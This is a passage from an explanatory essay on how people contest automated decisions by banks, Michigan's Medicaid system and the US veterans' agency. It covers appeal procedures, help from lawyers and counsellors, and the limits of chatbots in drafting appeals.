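This is some evidence that effort and attention hold people back more than beliefs do. But a few reassuring lines may not have changed what anyone believed, so they are a weak test of whether beliefs matter. A letter addressing people's beliefs about their eligibility did help in a trial by Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo, which studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but weren't receiving it. Within nine months, 11% of those told by letter that they were likely to be eligible had enrolled, compared with 6% of those who got no letter.

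In both trials, the government was inviting people to claim money. Appealing is harder because people have to tell the organisation that made the decision that it was wrong, and they may fear what it will do next. A reminder could still help someone who has set an appeal form aside, though the effect might be as modest as that of the emails telling student borrowers that they could see their credit scores.

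Outside social media, the best-documented mass reversals came when Michigan and Australia reviewed their own decisions. These reviews weren't experiments, and both governments acted under pressure from courts. Still, no appeal procedure in this research comes close to reversing as many decisions.

There is even less evidence on continuing payments during an appeal. Continued payments should remove one good reason for giving up, because a claimant like Gary could look for his payslips without living on a reduced benefit. They might also attract some weak appeals from people who want to delay repayment. Researchers running a trial would need to follow the cases to the end, because the number of appeals alone would not show how many were weak.

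Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users of some platforms can now appeal a removed post or a suspended account to a certified body outside the company. Appeals Centre Europe offers a free human review, which its *New EU Digital Right* advertises as "The Independent Appeal You Never Knew You Had". For people who believe that Facebook does what it wants, an outside reviewer is a better answer than a new form. But people have to know about the option to use it, and the slogan implies that many don't.

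The Oversight Board reviews moderation decisions by Meta, Facebook's owner. Its *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* recommends letting people with disabled accounts give written reasons for an appeal. It also recommends that platforms tell users whether and how AI played a part. Written reasons could give a reviewer facts that the software lacked, but only if the user knows what she is accused of doing.

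### What each procedure requires a person to know

The procedures differ in how much they depend on the person's own theory of what happened. For Ruth, the main options would work like this:

| Procedure | What Ruth has to do | What she has to know or believe |
|---|---|---|
| The bank checks every refusal against the applicant's payslip | Nothing | Nothing |
| The bank checks refusals that its software marks as doubtful | Nothing | Nothing, but her case has to look doubtful |
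| The bank sends her its record of her income with a reply form | Correct the figure and attach a payslip | What she earns |
| An employee reviews the refusal if she asks | Ask, and explain the problem | That the bank may be wrong and the employee can overrule the software |
| An outside body hears her appeal | Find the body, gather evidence and wait | That the bank may be wrong, that the body exists and that the bank will have to listen to it |

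Automatic checks help people who blame themselves or think that computers don't make mistakes. But checking only the doubtful cases would probably miss Ruth's. An income of £230 is so far below what the loan requires that the software would class her refusal as among the least doubtful. Daniel's 0.62 is closer to the threshold of 0.70, so an employee might open his file. The employee would still have to compare the recorded £2,400 with his payslip, because the forecast would look reasonable.

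The reply form requires very little, and it might have worked for Ruth's neighbour too, because he could correct a number without believing that anyone can argue with statistics. It wouldn't have worked for Danielle Johnson, whose recorded wages were right, or for someone who is afraid to annoy a lender she will need again next month.

Checking every refusal is the most expensive option, and it works only if the organisation wants to find its own mistakes. Even then, staff could check every payslip against the file and still apply an unlawful rule to every case.

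## Help from counsellors, lawyers and chatbots

Marie Noon used to manage a bank in Michigan, the state whose MiDAS software wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. She has a rare inflammatory disease and takes eight medications a day. In August 2025, after losing her private insurance, she applied for Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes or disabilities. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (July 2026) reports that Michigan refused her in September and didn't approve her until January, although she had qualified from the start. KFF Health News' longer version, *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, describes her as "tech-savvy", but she still wanted to give up several times.

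### Four months to correct a refusal

Noon had applied to Freedom to Work, a Medicaid program for disabled people with jobs. For some disabled people, Medicaid is supposed to count only half of what they earn. With a limit of $2,000 a month, for example, a disabled person earning $3,000 would qualify if the software counted $1,500, but not if it overlooked her disability and counted the full amount. Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova of the legal advocacy group Disability Rights Michigan, thinks the software made this mistake with Noon. She says the state already had everything it needed to show that Noon was disabled.

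The refusal notice stated that Noon wasn't disabled and gave incorrect information about her income. This left her better informed than Ruth, since she could see that the notice was wrong and knew which department to call. But when she phoned, the staff knew nothing about Freedom to Work. She spent months appealing and paid hundreds of dollars for medicines in the meantime.

Understanding the mistake was not enough for Noon. Her case is weaker evidence of how much a lawyer helps, because she might eventually have won without one. Reporters are also more likely to hear about people who keep going than about those who give up after the first phone call.

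In a hearing decision published by Michigan LARA, the state's licensing department, another woman got her Medicaid back through Freedom to Work. She also wanted help with her Medicare costs for earlier months, but she asked for that hearing too late. The software may not have caused her problem, but a lawyer could have warned her about the deadline.

Advocates can also notice a fault that affects many people. In September 2024 a lobbyist for Michigan's mental health providers wrote to a state official that the system was automatically moving disabled people into Plan First, which covers little beyond birth control and sexual health. A patient might have assumed she had filled in a form wrongly, but the providers could see the same thing happening to several people. Since January 2025, the software has had to check every other type of coverage before approving Plan First. The state told reporters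 the change was "not to correct system errors". Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the system, said it had found no anomalies that routinely caused refusals for disabled people.

### Who finds the errors in veterans' claims

Staff sometimes notice mistakes that claimants can't see. In November, Hogan (2026) reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* that employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had found an automated tool making mistakes that could delay or deny benefits. In July, Robles (2026) had reported in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* that a congresswoman was passing on similar complaints from staff.

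The War Horse, a news site about the military, describes one such tool, Automated Decision Support, which searches a veteran's file and federal records for important evidence, then writes a summary for the employee who decides the claim. Jason Anderson, who used to decide claims, said the tool made him faster, but he often had to find evidence it had missed. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, has his staff check that VA has looked at everything his clients sent. The department's inspector general found similar faults in 2023. VA says it has since improved the tool, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025.

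A veteran would have trouble discovering that a summary of his evidence omitted an important medical report. He knows what he sent, but the refusal of his claim may look like an ordinary judgment that his evidence was too weak. At a hearing in July, a VA official said that a trained employee decides every disability claim, FedScoop reported, but an employee who relies on an incomplete summary could still miss the report.

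Employees who report errors may also take a risk. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports that one worker had data showing that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims, and that VA approved his blog and later let him go.

VA does let software decide some claims for a different benefit, which goes to the families of veterans who died because of their service. *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), a report by VA's inspector general, covers about 8,100 of these decisions. At least 8,000 had a legal or procedural fault in the decision or the letter, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence, but the evidence supported paying most of these families. The inspector general estimated that at least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments totalling at least $2.7 million.

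Public Radio East's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) makes the glitch sound much worse for families than it was. The software could approve claims but not refuse them, and it sent any it couldn't approve to staff. A widow who read the headline might blame the software for refusing her claim, when an employee had probably made that decision.

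The faulty letters could still do harm. Many left out findings in the family's favor, which the law requires VA to include. These findings normally bind anyone who looks at the claim later, but a family that doesn't know about one may not think to rely on it in a dispute.

### Winning an appeal without understanding it

*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) examines how people in two places get help with disputes over housing and land. Around Boston, the researchers interviewed six people who had sought housing assistance, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority employees. Near Chennai, in southern India, they interviewed 20 applicants for land deeds, all from the Irula, a historically marginalized tribal community. They also interviewed six officials, and two coordinators and a lawyer who worked with a local non-profit.

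One of the Boston applicants was a woman from El Salvador whom the housing authority had refused priority status. She didn't want to appeal because she was grateful to be allowed to live in the United States and didn't like "to stir up trouble". Her case manager guided her through an appeal and she won, but she told the researchers that she still didn't understand why the authority had refused her and that she wouldn't appeal again.

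Her gratitude resembles that of the Indian borrowers who wouldn't criticize their loan apps. The case manager got the decision reversed without changing what she believed about complaining or teaching her why the authority had refused her. This suggests that the person affected by a mistake doesn't always need to understand it, provided that somebody else does, although Noon's case suggests that understanding it isn't always enough.

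Applicants needed clear information. Some of the Irula had gone to the land office several times without learning how to apply properly. Around Boston, people generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority, and some didn't know to expect one. But people who had this information could still not know how to make a persuasive case. One lawyer said that a tenant about to lose her housing might just apologize and promise not to repeat the behavior. He would instead explain that she was in treatment for anxiety and depression, and that her doctor would review her medication. This gives the authority a reason to expect her behavior to change.

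The coordinators near Chennai also had to deal with officials who sometimes asked for bribes or claimed that they had never received an application. They told families to keep copies, and had officials sign and date a copy at each follow-up visit. They also went to meetings with women who were afraid to speak to officials alone. In one case, an official had repeatedly refused to issue widows' benefit cards to women whose husbands had disappeared, because they had no death certificates. When the women went to his office as a group, the protest attracted media attention and he issued the cards at once.

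No algorithm made the decisions in either place. Karusala and colleagues chose these places because governments are developing software for similar decisions and the existing obstacles might carry over. Some probably would, because software doesn't make people less afraid of officials or give them longer to reply, and it can't show a nervous applicant which facts matter. But the coordinators' good relations with officials might be less useful if those officials could no longer change the result.

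Software could also make helpers more useful. A faulty program can make the same mistake about everyone in the same position, whereas applicants judged by people may meet different officials. A lawyer who sees ten people affected by the same mistake may recognize the pattern. One of the Boston lawyers was already preparing a case against software that private landlords used to screen tenants. Housing groups put him in touch with people the software had rejected, and the investigation included testing different applications.

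Karusala and colleagues recruited many of the applicants through the people who had helped them, and they didn't compare the results of appeals with and without help. Their study therefore gives a good account of what helpers do but can't show how much their help improves an applicant's chances on appeal.

### Software for counsellors

Counsellors who dispute automated decisions for other people may need their own tools. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting the results of a system that detects welfare fraud. The researchers analysed what counsellors needed to know, drew up requirements for the interface, and then designed and evaluated rough and detailed versions of it.

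The counsellors gave priority to information about procedure and to tools for exploring the system's predictions. They also wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how clients might feel. A client who has just learned that a computer has flagged her for possible fraud may be too upset to study a chart of risk factors, but her counsellor could go through it first and tell her what she needs to know.

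Changing the inputs to a prediction and seeing how the result changes could help a counsellor find the kind of mistake that defeated many people under Robodebt. Suppose Gary's counsellor could enter his real earnings for each fortnight and see the debt fall from $2,600 to zero. She would learn that the problem was the averaging of his earnings, and she could recognize it more quickly with the next client. Most clients receive too few decisions for it to be worth learning such a tool themselves.

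Schmude and colleagues found that explanations could help counsellors see grounds for a challenge and discuss them with clients, but that human intervention remained crucial. The findings concern support for counsellors' work and don't show that clients would win more cases. To test that, researchers could give the interface to some advice offices and not others, then compare how many wrong fraud findings each group got reversed.

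### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot can help somebody write a complaint at any hour, without an appointment. Chip, a Vietnam veteran of about 80, told The War Horse that he had used ChatGPT for a supplemental disability claim, which asks the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to reconsider a claim based on new evidence. He entered his symptoms, asked for a written account and proofread it several times. Six weeks later, the VA gave him its highest disability rating, which added $2,000 to his monthly payment.

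This is an actual decision in a claimant's favor, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT changed the outcome, since VA might have accepted the same facts in Chip's own words. He also had advantages that many claimants lack. He was a retired software developer, and he knew his symptoms well enough to check the account.

Ruth would have a harder time because she doesn't know what went wrong. If she asks a chatbot to write a complaint about her bank's prejudice against cleaners, she may get a fluent letter that repeats her folk theory about discrimination and never mentions her income. If she asks what might have caused the refusal, it may suggest requesting a copy of her data, which would lead her to the missing zero. A good chatbot might suggest this even if she asked only for the letter. But it can't tell her which explanation is right because it doesn't have access to the bank's file.

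Researchers have designed chatbots to correct misunderstandings. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes one that answers questions about an applicant's predicted score. If the user draws a conclusion that the explanation doesn't support, the chatbot says why and shows a second explanation that answers the user's question. For instance, Daniel might see that income counted heavily against him and conclude that a small raise would get him the loan. The chatbot could point out that the first explanation doesn't show this, then show him how much more he would have to earn. Neither explanation would reveal the swapped digits in his file.

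A chatbot can also create a new misunderstanding. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), five people used a chatbot that explained a medical prediction model. When asked what kind of model had made the predictions, one named the language model behind the chatbot. Participants still rated the chatbot as clearer than a screen of charts and felt they understood the system better. Five people are too few to show how common this confusion is, but someone refused a loan who made the same mistake might dispute the decision with the chatbot and think she had complained to the bank.

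When chatbots give legal advice, they sometimes invent cases or misstate rules. Few claimants could check a paragraph about case law the way Chip could check one about his symptoms against his own memory. An invented case could make a tribunal doubt the rest of an honest appeal. A benefits adviser could catch such errors, and might need less time to correct a draft than to write one.

If chatbots make appeals easier to write, tribunals may receive more of them, including good ones from people who would otherwise have given up, but someone still has to read them. A veteran's appeal can already involve thousands of pieces of evidence, and VA now expects its most experienced appeal lawyers to draft four decisions a week instead of three. One lawyer who left in January told The War Horse that exhausted colleagues would miss things. Longer, more polished appeals could make this worse if the important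 fact is hard to find, which is why Ruth's best appeal would be two sentences and a payslip.

### People who never ask for help

Lawyers and advisers can help only as many people as their funding allows. A housing official told Karusala and colleagues that because legal services around Boston were scarce, most organisations focused on people about to lose their homes, and fewer helped those whose applications had failed. In Michigan, Kolosova's group was hearing from perhaps two or three people a month about Freedom to Work refusals. Nobody knows how many others had the same problem and didn't call. Kolosova told NPR that the state shouldn't have to depend on individual caseworkers to spot such mistakes.

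People also have to know that they need help. Debus said that most veterans are reluctant to apply for benefits because they are embarrassed or feel they don't deserve them. Such a veteran may take a refusal as confirmation that they don't deserve benefits, and never call a lawyer. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that free legal help would mostly reach people who had already decided to make a claim, and the Boston interviews give this some support. The housing authority there enclosed details of legal services with its refusals, but many people may not have used them.

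The coordinators near Chennai went from door to door in the Irula villages without waiting for people to ask, and recorded which families lacked a land deed, identity documents or a permanent house. This worked partly because the villages were small and the coordinators were Irula themselves. Around Boston, case managers tried to reach people through schools and the housing court, and lawyers were experimenting with temporary clinics.

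Karusala and colleagues suggest that software could ask applicants whether they would like an advocate to contact them. Ruth could say yes when she applied for the loan, before she had any reason to suspect a mistake or blame herself for the refusal. The advocate could then ask the bank what income it had recorded. But an advocacy group with three lawyers couldn't call everyone who said yes. It would have to choose whom to help, perhaps knowing only that software had rejected them.
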